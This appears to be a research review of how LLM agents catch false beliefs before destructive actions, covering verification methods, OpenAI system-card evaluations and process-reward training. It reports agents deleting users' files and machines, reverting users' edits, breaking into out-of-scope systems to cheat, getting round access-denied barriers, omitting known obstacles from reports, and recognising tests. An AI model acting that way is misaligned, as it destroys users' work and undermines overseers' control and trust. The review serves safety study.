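They pause a run and ask the model a yes-or-no question about its surroundings, such as whether a key is in a box. They then compare the raw scores, called logits, that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Let s be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" when the model has the full history. Let b be the same difference when it has only the question, which captures any bias from the wording. If y is +1 when the true answer is yes and −1 when it is no, then

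A = y(s − b)

A positive A means the model leans towards the truth, and a negative A means it leans away. To test the method, Wang and colleagues compared the answers with what agents wrote next in 100 cases. The answers matched the agent's next thought 96% of the time when that thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

They then collected 100 cases in which trained agents had ignored an observation, and measured A at three moments. Before the action, A was close to zero, so the agent had no strong belief either way. After the action but before its result, A was strongly negative, because the agent now expected the wrong outcome. After the agent saw the result, A rose a little but stayed negative, so the agent still held its false expectation despite the evidence against it.

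When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, which included the crucial observation, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia, so a long, crowded history does not explain it. They had selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so 95% is not the rate at which agents ignore observations in general. In another experiment, they added a correct description of the surroundings to the history, and the agents succeeded much more often, so those agents could act sensibly once they had the right belief.

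After each action, the remedy, *estimate-verify-update*, has the agent write what it expected to happen, how that compares with what it observed, and a revised summary of its surroundings. The agent then chooses its next action based on the summary, which replaces most of the history.

Wang and colleagues tried this in two simulations of household chores, ALFWorld and VirtualHome, and one of school science experiments, ScienceWorld. Changing only the instructions to a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, raised its success rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points. With ReAct, for example, it went from 47.6% to 49.8% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, a difference of about three tasks out of 134. Training small models to follow the procedure raised their success rate by 10.4 points on average. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, went from 52.8% to 70.8% on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks.

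These results only partly support the idea that models just need a procedure to draw out abilities they already have. If a procedure were all they needed, instructions should capture most of the benefit. However, the comparison is imperfect because the trained models were far smaller and had more room to improve.

The model writes the estimate after the new observation is already in its context, when instructed to state what it expected to see and what it actually saw. Despite its name, the estimate is therefore not a true prediction, because the model can adjust its account of what it expected. BlackSwan avoids this problem by taking the prediction first. Saving the estimate before the tool returned its result would be stricter, but these experiments don't show whether it would help more.

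In one comparison, the summary cut average token use per task from 1,213 to 893, even though the agent wrote more at each turn. But the summary could also omit important facts, because Wang and colleagues tell the agent to leave out irrelevant objects. An agent whose goal is to remove a volume might judge the files on it irrelevant and leave out the one fact that should have stopped it.

Estimate-verify-update also works only after an action has run. If that action is a deletion, the agent discovers the contradiction too late. The method can still prevent damage when an earlier, harmless step produces the contradiction. For example, if Gemini CLI had recorded that its new folder did not exist, it would have had a reason not to start moving files.

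### Three other ways to check

ACCORD uses a second agent to review each proposed write. This agent receives the write, the task and the history, rereads what the first agent has seen, and can run read-only checks to find any missing information. It approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, the first agent receives only the observed facts, not the second agent's opinion, and tries again.

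Jiang and colleagues combined rereading with new checks because they found that agents sometimes failed to obtain the information they needed and sometimes overlooked information they already had. They examined 30 failed runs on AppWorld and 30 on ALFWorld, all with GPT-5-mini. On AppWorld, the agent never obtained the needed information in 11 runs and overlooked it in 10. On ALFWorld, it never obtained the information in 8 runs and overlooked it in 20. The samples are small, and a language model labelled the AppWorld runs, but the results suggest that adding checks alone would not prevent a large share of failures.

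With GPT-5-mini, ACCORD raised completion on AppWorld's challenge tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. Most of the gain came from Jiang and colleagues' instructions telling the first agent to explore before acting and to inspect content instead of guessing it, which alone raised completion to 60.4%. On the easier tasks, the instructions raised completion from 63.7% to 72.0%, and adding the second agent raised it to 78.0%. These results are good evidence that models can check more than they usually do, but weaker evidence that a second agent must intercept every write to make them do so.

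ACCORD and BlackSwan both block a write only when an observation confirms a problem. ACCORD's second agent works through a checklist of what the action requires and approves by default, while BlackSwan's model must first write down how the action might be wrong.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, consider what to check when the agent cannot afford to check everything. Their method, EnvProbe, keeps a list of separate beliefs, such as whether a tool is available. Each check uses up a step that the agent could have spent on the task, and the agent has a fixed budget of checks. It gives each belief a score:

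priority = criticality + dependency + staleness + uncertainty

Criticality is how important a belief is to the task, and dependency is how closely the next action relies on that belief. Staleness grows with the time since the agent last verified the belief, and uncertainty is one minus the agent's stated confidence. The agent checks the belief with the highest score if that score passes a threshold and some budget remains.

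On tasks with interdependent tools, 43.1% of the EnvProbe agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% for an agent that checked at regular intervals. On spatial tasks, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. These results are tentative because Song and Cai tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They also recorded no EnvProbe check that corrected a wrong belief in the tool tasks, where the gain was largest, which they attribute to limitations in the scoring.

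Their analysis of uncertainty is more useful. An agent that checks only the beliefs it reports doubting will miss the false beliefs it is confident in. If it is confident in 60% of its false beliefs, it can catch at most 40% of them. Uncertainty still had some practical value. Removing it from the score improved the agent's beliefs but cut task success from 20.5% to 8.2%, apparently because the agent spent too many steps on checks.

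The score doesn't account for the damage a deletion could do. Criticality measures how much a belief matters to completing the task, and a delete command succeeds whether or not the volume is empty. An agent that ranked its checks by this score might never check whether the volume was empty. That check would rank near the top if the score multiplied the probability that a belief is false by the damage that would result from acting on it.

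*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes InferAct, a method that relies on the agent's past behaviour instead of new checks. It runs only before actions that its designers have marked as critical, such as a purchase. A model reads the agent's steps, infers what task the agent seems to be doing, and compares that task with the user's request. InferAct alerts the user if the two do not match and the agent does not appear to be progressing towards the request. In one example, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, but the agent had selected custom-sized ones.

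InferAct might well have caught the GPT-5.6 incident, because anyone reading that agent's commands would infer that its task was to delete machines 5, 6 and 7. It would do little in the storage example unless the agent had already listed the files, since deleting a volume with the right name matches the request exactly. Fang and colleagues tested InferAct with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on three kinds of task. It achieved the best balance between missed errors and false alarms in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, though sometimes by a small margin. With GPT-4 Turbo on WebShop, it scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.54 for the best alternative. InferAct also involves the user, who can say whether the files matter.

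| Method | Evidence it uses | When it can catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| BlackSwan | Earlier output, and new checks of written suspicions | Before the write |
| ACCORD | Earlier output, and new checks of what the write requires | Before the write |
| EnvProbe | A new check of the highest-scoring belief | Before the write, if the relevant belief gets a check |
| InferAct | The agent's earlier steps and their results | Before the write, if those already reveal the mistake |
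| Estimate-verify-update | The result of the last action | After that action and before the next one |

### Whether a model can correct itself

All five methods ask a language model to find faults in a language model's work, often its own. The best-known reason to doubt that this works comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. On reasoning problems, models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises the result as a drop in performance on every benchmark. If the same holds for agents, asking one to reconsider a deletion could make it sound more careful without making it safer.

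Newer agents have shown the same weakness as the models of 2023. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini criticise and revise each write action without consulting the environment, a method called Self-Refine. Completion fell from 42.0% to 40.1% on AppWorld's challenge tasks and from 70.6% to 62.4% on ALFWorld. They found that the model often made false assumptions about its surroundings and then confidently rejected actions because of them. When Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 reflect several times before acting, it used more reasoning tokens than with estimate-verify-update but completed fewer ALFWorld tasks (46.3% against 49.8%).

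Defenders of checking can reply that a read-only check supplies the outside feedback that intrinsic self-correction lacks. A file listing, for example, comes from the storage system and would be the same whatever the agent believed. Song and Cai argue that reflection cannot reliably correct a belief when the necessary evidence is missing. The results with GPT-5-mini are consistent with this argument, since ACCORD helped the same model that Self-Refine had hurt. But they do not isolate the effect of checks, because ACCORD also gave the agent new instructions. Oh and colleagues' comparison of written and unwritten suspicions does not isolate it either, because every version could read the environment.

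The reply also covers only the testing. The model still relies on its own beliefs to choose what to test, so the objection by Huang and colleagues applies fully to that stage. For example, to catch the misquoted command that wiped a drive, Cursor's agent would have had to consider that Windows might parse the command differently than intended. Because the same model writes both the command and the list of possible errors, the misunderstanding behind the command can also keep the relevant error off the list.

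BlackSwan's failures suggest that this happens often. Before the action that ends an AppWorld task, the model checks which parts of the task are not yet done. This is the last chance to notice that something is missing. BlackSwan rejected this final action in only 20.7% of failed tasks. In the rest, the model either flagged no problem or flagged a possible one and failed to confirm it.

A check can also look in the wrong place. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks read from the app where the error lay. BlackSwan reduced that share to 11.3%, which is probably the clearest benefit of naming a suspicion before choosing a check. A check in the right place can still be uninformative. For example, listing the folder's contents might not have helped the agent that reportedly mistook a user's profile folder for a backup. Choosing a check that can distinguish a profile folder from a backup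 takes some understanding of how the mistake could have happened.

A destructive command may run unchecked if the software misclassifies it as a read. AppWorld labels its functions by type of web request, so software can tell reads from writes. For environments without such labels, Jiang and colleagues use a language model to classify functions from their descriptions. Command-line scripts are harder to classify because one script can both read and write, and a short name such as "npm run db:push" does not show whether the command will delete a table.

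Finally, the agent may run the right check, get the correct result and still keep its old belief, as the agents studied by Wang and colleagues did with results that were only a turn old. Those agents needed to respond differently to what they read, either through training or through a procedure that forced them to compare it with their beliefs. Running more checks would not have helped them.

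## The case for training agents on planted surprises

Procedures like BlackSwan protect data only where somebody has added them to the agent. If another company puts the same model in its own product with different instructions, the model goes back to its earlier behavior. Instructions can also disappear partway through a run, as they did in the 28 user reports where the software had shortened a long conversation. The alternative is to plant contradictions in the model's training rollouts and reward it for handling them well, so that the right response becomes part of the model. Wang and colleagues found a hint that this could work better, since their procedure helped small models trained on it more than it helped a large model that only received instructions.

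Since at least December 2025, OpenAI has trained the models behind its coding agent, Codex, with one kind of planted surprise, in which somebody else edits the files the agent is working on. The agents mostly got better at leaving those edits alone. But one model that scored well on this usually lost the user's work when asked to undo its own work.

### How rewards can teach an agent to push on

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the choices that earned above-average rewards more likely. In a hypothetical coding task, the outcome reward is 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Halfway through, the agent opens a file and finds ten lines it did not write. It can restore its own version, work around the new lines, or stop and ask. Suppose restoring its version leads to a pass 90% of the time, and working around the new lines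 leads to a pass 70% of the time because they complicate the job. Nobody answers questions in this automated run, so asking never leads to a pass.

If the agent starts out choosing these options 30%, 40% and 30% of the time, its average reward is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55

Restoring earns 0.35 more reward than that average, working around earns 0.15 more, and asking earns 0.55 less. Training therefore pushes the agent towards overwriting the lines and strongly away from asking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the tests check the agent's feature but not the ten lines, so deleting them doesn't reduce the reward.

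The developer could add a bonus of 0.5 whenever the ten lines survive. The developer could also add a simulated user who answers questions, so that asking leads to a pass 95% of the time but reduces the reward by 0.1 for the interruption. The table shows the expected reward in each case.

| Choice | Tests only | With the bonus | With the bonus and a user who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore its own version | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
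| Work around the new lines | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Stop and ask | 0 | 0.50 | 1.35 |

The bonus alone is enough to stop the agent from overwriting other people's lines, but asking those people still earns less reward than overwriting. The agent therefore learns to leave their work alone and not to consult them. Asking becomes the best choice only when somebody answers.

If asking carried no penalty, the agent would do better by asking in ordinary rollouts too, where it would otherwise pass 90% of the time. With any penalty between 0.05 and 0.25, it asks only when it finds the strange lines.

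An agent may also learn to overwrite edits because it has always trained alone. When nobody else is working in the project, the agent almost certainly caused any unexpected change to a file itself, perhaps as a side effect of an earlier command, and undoing the change is usually right. The habit becomes dangerous when a person is editing the same project, because the agent could erase that person's work.

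### A simulated user who edits the same files

That may be what happened to Codex, although OpenAI does not give a cause. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-5.2-Codex, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a rollout. It also warns that simple requests can hide dangerous commands. An agent told to "clean the folder" may run a Git command that deletes every file Git is not tracking, and one told to "reset the branch" may run a command that discards all uncommitted changes, no matter who made them.

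To fix this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning. While the agent worked, this user made edits that conflicted with the agent's, and the agent received a reward if it did not revert them, similar to the bonus in the example above. OpenAI does not say whether the simulated user also answered questions, so the training may have taught the agent to leave the edits alone without teaching it to ask about them.

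According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the next model had the same training, and OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the model "gracefully clarifies conflicting edits with the user before proceeding". Developers who use the model outside that program have to write their own instructions.

Codex's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs commands, would not have solved the problem, because by default it only blocks edits outside the user's project, and the user's own edits are inside the project.

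OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores for four models on two tests, with higher scores being better. The first measures how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. The second requires the model to undo its own changes after a long run without disturbing the user's.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
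| Destructive action avoidance | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Perfect reversion of the agent's own work | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| User's work preserved during reversion | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

If the scores are shares of test runs, the failure rate on the first test fell from 24% to 10%, a large improvement. It is less clear how much of this came from training with the simulated user. GPT-5.2-Codex already had that training, so its score of 0.76 is not a baseline without it. The biggest rise, to 0.88, coincided with both the new instructions about clarifying conflicts and a more capable model. The later differences are only a few points, and OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error, so the dip at GPT-5.4 may be noise.

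### Undoing its own work and nobody else's

GPT-5.3-Codex was the second-best model at avoiding destruction and the worst at undoing its own work. The third row of the table suggests that the changes it reverted included the user's, unless OpenAI counts an unfinished reversion as a failure to preserve the user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.08 on that row, whereas an agent that training had made too timid to revert anything would leave all of the user's work in place and score close to 1.

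The agent could produce this result with a single command that resets the project to its last saved version. The command is quick and removes the user's edits along with the agent's, which looks like success to an agent that remembers only its own edits. In the earlier training, reverting the user's changes was a mistake the agent could make while doing another task, but in the second test the task itself is to revert changes. The model seems to have learned not to revert files while doing something else, without learning to check whose changes it is about to remove.

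Similarly, an agent can learn to leave unexpected files alone while writing code, but still delete them when told to delete the storage volume.

OpenAI says destructive actions are especially common when a task involves deletion, such as reverting files or cleaning up, in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing. It wants an agent to distinguish its own work from the user's, protect the user's by default, and recover from mistakes. It therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work that was only "implicit". Presumably the agent had to work out which edits belonged to the user without being told.

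GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 on perfect reversion, nearly three times GPT-5.4's 0.18, but only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on preserving the user's work (0.57 against 0.53). OpenAI does not define the two measures. If a perfect reversion must also leave the user's work intact, then among the runs in which that work survived, GPT-5.4 completed the reversion in about a third (0.18 / 0.53) and GPT-5.5 in about nine-tenths (0.52 / 0.57). Most of the gain would then have come from removing the agent's own changes more completely. GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in about 43% of runs. OpenAI chose these runs to be difficult, so that is not the rate in everyday use, but it is a poor result because preserving the user's work is the skill that matters most to the user.

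GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work far more often than either Codex model, but OpenAI does not say whether it had an early version of the reversion training. If it didn't, something else produced the largest improvement in that row, perhaps a better memory for long runs. To undo only its own edits, an agent has to know what it wrote hours earlier, possibly after the software has shortened the conversation. Keeping a list of its edits as it works would make that much easier, and training could reward it for doing so.

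### Removing the cautious instructions

Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested and released its models with extra instructions designed to stop them from overwriting data. Such instructions can make an agent less useful, because it may stop for trivial reasons. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to train the caution into the model so that it could work more independently without the extra instructions. The test now also counted whether the agent completed its task.

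| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided it and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the smallest. Sol's score of 0.83 can safely be compared only with the others in its own table, so it does not show that Sol was worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 in the earlier series. OpenAI now describes the test as completing tasks without overwriting changes and data that the testers deliberately inject to cause trouble, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on it after scoring 0.90 in its own safety document. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores come from recent versions of older models and may differ slightly from those it first published. The 0.44 has no earlier counterpart.

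The share of runs with an overwrite rose from 12% with GPT-5.5 to 17% with Sol, although OpenAI calls the difference slight. Even this comparison is ambiguous, because OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 kept its cautious instructions for the new test. If it did, training replaced most of their effect. If it did not, Sol was simply more likely to overwrite data than its predecessor.

The combined score is meant to catch agents that protect data by doing nothing, which would score 1 for avoidance but 0 for the combination. Sol spared the data but failed the task in 39% of runs, and the scores do not show why. It may have stopped to ask a reasonable question that nobody answered, or it may have tried and written bad code, and the difference matters to a user whose files are at risk.

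Within the GPT-5.6 family, caution does not seem to make models less competent. The smaller models overwrote data more often and also completed fewer tasks. Among runs in which the model overwrote nothing, Sol completed the task in 53%, Terra in 46% and Luna in 44%. A model that understands a project better is probably more able to finish the task without overwriting someone's edits.

Eight days after OpenAI published those scores, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) relayed a report from The Register that OpenAI had confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files without authorisation. The company called the deletions rare mistakes made in good faith. The reports show that the training was not enough by itself, but they do not prove that it failed, because a model that fails 17% of a deliberately hard test will make some mistakes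 in ordinary use.

### Whether the lesson carries over

Other people's edits are an unusually convenient surprise to train on. The agent tends to come across them without looking, because the file it opens differs from the one it remembers, and the right response is nearly always to leave the edits alone. The files on the supposedly empty volume are a harder case. The agent may never see them unless it runs a check, and if it does find them, it still has instructions to delete the volume and must work out whether the files make those instructions wrong.

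GPT-5.3-Codex is the best evidence that what a model learns from this training can fail to generalise. The reversion test also involved a coding agent and a user's edits, and only the task changed, but the model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.08. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap overstates the failure to generalise, but a model that had learned to protect other people's work should have done better. The agent that deleted the wrong virtual machines was running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also been trained not to overwrite user data.

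OpenAI has also trained its models to ask before certain actions, whether or not anything surprising has happened. On tests of this behaviour, Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communications and 0.93 for other actions that needed confirmation. These scores can't be compared directly with those from the overwriting test because the tests are too different. But a rule about purchases is probably easier to learn, since the agent knows when it is about to buy something but may not know that a volume already contains data. A similar rule for deletions would apply even when the agent has noticed nothing odd, but it would cause more interruptions.

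With its next generation, OpenAI aimed for judgment that carries over to situations not covered in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on a large and varied set of examples that apply the company's written principles to realistic situations, along with lessons in what common sense looks like for an agent.

One of OpenAI's tests checks for this kind of transfer. Testers gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that was easier to break into but outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted systems of this kind, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and that training seems to have generalised. In another test, which OpenAI built after training was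 complete, models met a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

These results make it more plausible that broad training can succeed where narrow training did not. However, both tests measure whether an agent respects a boundary, and an agent can respect every boundary and still be wrong about what is on a disk.

OpenAI came closer to planted surprises when it tested "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It changed something partway through each of 49 tasks, for example by revoking a permission, and the agents responded acceptably in 45. They passed all 17 cases in which a permission explicitly changed. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, an agent that failed 16% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all.

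The agents did worse when the limits of their authority changed unannounced and they had to infer the change from records and context. OpenAI flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples when five other tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. Most contradictions that precede a deletion are also unannounced.

It would help to know whether the broader training also improved Astra's handling of other people's edits. OpenAI's earlier safety documents included the overwriting test in their model-safety evaluations. The test is missing from that part of both Astra's document and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two smaller models. Astra's workplace tests count destructive actions, but in office software rather than in code that someone else is editing.

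In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's summary that its November models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If an agent notices a contradiction but doesn't report it, the user loses a chance to catch the mistake. Rewarding an agent only for what it does to files would not necessarily fix this, because the reward does not depend on what the agent reports.

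Planting surprises also carries the specific risk that the model learns to recognise them. Simulated users may make edits that real people would not, at moments that suit the exercise. A model could then learn to be careful when an edit looks staged and keep overwriting other edits. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the hacking exercises, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible. After excluding the replayed tasks in which either model voiced such suspicions, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious violations with Astra, so the suspicions do not explain most of its improvement. However, OpenAI could only exclude tasks where a model wrote its suspicions down.

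A more direct experiment would test a model on kinds of contradiction left out of its training. Developers could train the model on missing files and edits it didn't make, then test it on full volumes and on two paths that lead to the same folder. Comparing it with a second model that had the same amount of training but no planted surprises would show how much the surprises contributed. OpenAI published no such comparison with its avoidance scores, so we can't tell whether better training or a better model explains them.

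### What else to plant, and how often

The next step is to plant facts that the agent can discover only by checking. In some training tasks, volumes described as empty in the instructions could actually be full, and the agent would receive a large penalty for deleting them. An agent that listed the contents first would avoid the penalty. Over many rollouts, it should learn to check whenever the expected loss from not checking exceeds the loss from checking, which is the rule pL > c from the storage example.

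The agent would learn a value of p from its training, though, and developers have to plant surprises far more often than they occur in real life or the agent would hardly ever meet one. Suppose that the agent has the wrong volume in 30% of training tasks but in only 2% of real ones. Suppose also that it registers nothing more specific than "some files", which it would see on 90% of wrong volumes and 30% of right ones. In real use, the probability of a wrong volume after such a listing is 6%. An agent that had absorbed the training frequencies would act as though it were

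(0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

If a wrong deletion were ten times as bad as an unnecessary question, the agent should go ahead when the chance of a wrong deletion is 6%, but it would stop and ask if it put that chance at 56%. Most of its questions would then be false alarms. Developers could reduce these by mixing in many rollouts where the odd observation turns out to be harmless, so that the agent learns which details matter. For example, it should stop if it finds invoices on a volume it expected to be empty, but not if it finds only a lost+found directory.

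Excessive checking would do less harm than excessive asking, since listing a volume takes almost no effort. But a penalty for the final result is a slow way to teach checking. When 70% of the training volumes are the right ones to delete, an agent that deletes without looking usually gets the full reward, and only the remaining rollouts can teach it to look first.

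## The case for rewarding the check as well as the result

Supporters of process supervision think training should mark a careless deletion wrong even when it does no harm, because the same habit will eventually destroy something valuable. A reward based only on the outcome can't do this, because listing a volume's contents doesn't change the volume, so the result is the same whether or not the agent checked before deleting.

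Successes of this kind are common in at least one setting. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench, a test in which agents change flight bookings and shop orders under a written policy. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking a rule or telling a customer something that the data did not support. GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models tested, and many of the violations were misstatements rather than careless writes. The range therefore doesn't measure how often agents skip a check, but it does show that an outcome score can miss many violations.

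### Scoring four deletions

Let R be the final reward, r_k the reward for step k, and T the last step. Let γ be a discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return from step t, which is the total that training credits to that step, is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{T−t} r_T + γ^{T−t} R

With an outcome reward alone, every per-step reward r is zero and the return reduces to γ^{T−t} R, as *SLEA-RL* (2026) sets out. Every step of a successful run then gets credit, including the reckless ones. If γ is below 1, an extra check slightly lowers the return because it delays the final reward by one step.

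Suppose an agent deletes a volume in each of four rollouts, on different tasks, and lists the volume's contents first in two of them. The final reward is 1 if nobody loses data and 0 otherwise. The step reward is +0.6 for listing the contents before deleting the volume and −0.6 for deleting it without listing them. The discount factor γ is 1.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Against the average | With step reward | Against the average |
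|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, no harm | 1 | +0.5 | 1.6 | +1.1 |
| Did not list, no harm | 1 | +0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Listed, data lost | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Did not list, data lost | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

The outcome reward reinforces the lucky deletion as much as the careful one. With the step reward, training discourages both unchecked deletions, though it discourages the lucky one only slightly. If the step reward were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the lucky deletion would still score above average, so training would reinforce it.

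The third row is awkward because it combines two cases. If the listing came back empty, as it does for one wrong volume in ten in the storage example, the agent acted sensibly and was unlucky, so a small positive score is fair. But if the listing showed invoices and the agent deleted the volume anyway, the step reward reinforces the behavior it was supposed to prevent. The reward for checking therefore has to depend on how the agent responds to what it finds.

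A developer could instead give the final reward only to runs that also made the check, so that the first row gets 1 and the others get 0. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) train question-answering agents this way, with a score that is 1 only if the answer is correct and the agent has cited the complete evidence for it.

### Where the idea came from

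Process supervision of language models grew out of work on mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared models that learned from final answers with models that learned from reasoning steps. Both kinds got similar shares of grade-school problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3% in one comparison. But the best model rewarded directly for final answers had at least one faulty step in 12.4% of the problems it got right, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with step labels.

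People marked the first major mistake in each solution, and Uesato and colleagues used these step labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step as it comes. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues did the same in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. When their process reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers, although the two graders were trained on different data. Lightman and colleagues never trained the problem-solving model to raise these scores, so their results show that a grader can pick out good solutions, but not what happens when a model learns to score well with it.

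One early finding counts against paying for step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels. Training against that model cut faulty reasoning to 5.5%. This probably works in arithmetic because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. But in the storage example, 98% of unchecked deletions hit the right volume, so we can tell almost nothing from the outcomes about which deletions were careless.

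### What changes when steps alter the world

A model can go back a line to fix a mistake in algebra, but an agent can't undo deleting a volume. An agent's steps are also harder to grade. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. The annotators had computer science degrees, had passed a test, and could see official solutions and labels suggested by three strong models. Two people labelled each run, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps. That agreement is respectable, but few developers could afford to label data this way at the volume training needs.

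Each step got +1 if it was correct and useful, −1 if it was wrong or harmful, and 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference. The 0 score means an agent isn't punished for exploring. But it's unclear how to score a listing that confirms a volume is empty, which might earn +1 for reducing uncertainty or 0 for changing nothing. If an agent deletes a volume without listing its contents, the transcript is the same whether the volume was empty or full, so a grader that sees only the transcript can mark the step as careless but can't determine whether it did damage.

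### Estimating what a step is worth

Because labels are expensive, researchers often estimate a step's value by running the agent several times from that step and averaging the final results. One standard method in mathematics uses eight continuations per step, according to *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025).

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, adapts this to agents. The agent attempts the same tasks many times, and a program groups the runs that share a history s and then take the same action a. The estimated value is

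Q̂(s, a) = the average return, from that point on, of all runs that passed through s and a

A process reward model learns to predict these values, the agent trains to choose steps that the reward model scores highly, and the cycle repeats. Over three cycles, a small Llama model went from completing 64.9% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks to completing 88.1%. GPT-4o, working from instructions alone, completed 65.7%.

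A value of this kind is assigned to a step but calculated only from outcomes, so it can bring back the fault that process supervision was meant to fix. If all eight continuations start from a copy of a volume that really was empty, the unchecked deletion never does any harm and gets a perfect value. If each continuation instead draws a fresh volume, and 2% of those volumes are wrong, there is still an 85% chance (0.98^8) that all eight unchecked deletions do no harm. To avoid this, the developer would have to plant many more wrong volumes, run far more continuations, or stop estimating and judge the step directly.

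The estimate also depends on how well the agent uses what it learns. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports that outcome rewards rose during training while agents became no better at seeking information. It suggests this happens because an informative action earns little reward if the agent fails to update its beliefs afterwards. An agent with belief inertia that lists a volume, sees files and deletes it anyway does no better than one that never looked, so the estimated value of the listing is zero. Rewarding checks probably has to be combined with training the agent to respond to what they show.

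Meng and colleagues measure a step's worth by comparison. Their agent can search, read a passage, verify that a text supports a claim, or give its answer. They save the state of its tools before a decision, then run the rest of the task twice, once with the action the agent chose and once with a feasible alternative. The difference in final score is one noisy measurement of what the choice was worth. Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a predictor supplies a provisional credit d for each, and the method replays a random selection. The credit becomes

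credit = d + (S / q)(D − d)

where D is the measured difference, q is the probability of replaying that decision, and S is 1 if the replay happened and 0 if it did not. A decision with a one-in-four chance of replay thus has its prediction error counted four times when the replay does happen, and the errors cancel out on average.

Agents trained this way gave a correct answer with complete evidence on 56.7% of questions in one test and 36.8% in a harder one. A baseline given the same number of replays scored 52.5% and 33.0%. Removing the credit for verification steps lowered the score on the harder test by 1.1 points, so that credit accounts for some but not all of the gain. The method also requires restoring the state exactly, which for deletions means training on disposable or simulated disks.

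### Paying for reflection

Some developers skip estimation and write rules about which steps deserve a reward. In *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agent tags its steps as planning, exploration or reflection. A program rewards the steps that help solve the problem, and the agent is also rewarded for the final outcome. A model with 7 billion parameters completed 83.6% of tasks on the hardest unfamiliar test, with fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. Recovery is close to what a surprised agent needs, but an agent can't recover after deleting the volume it would need to do so.

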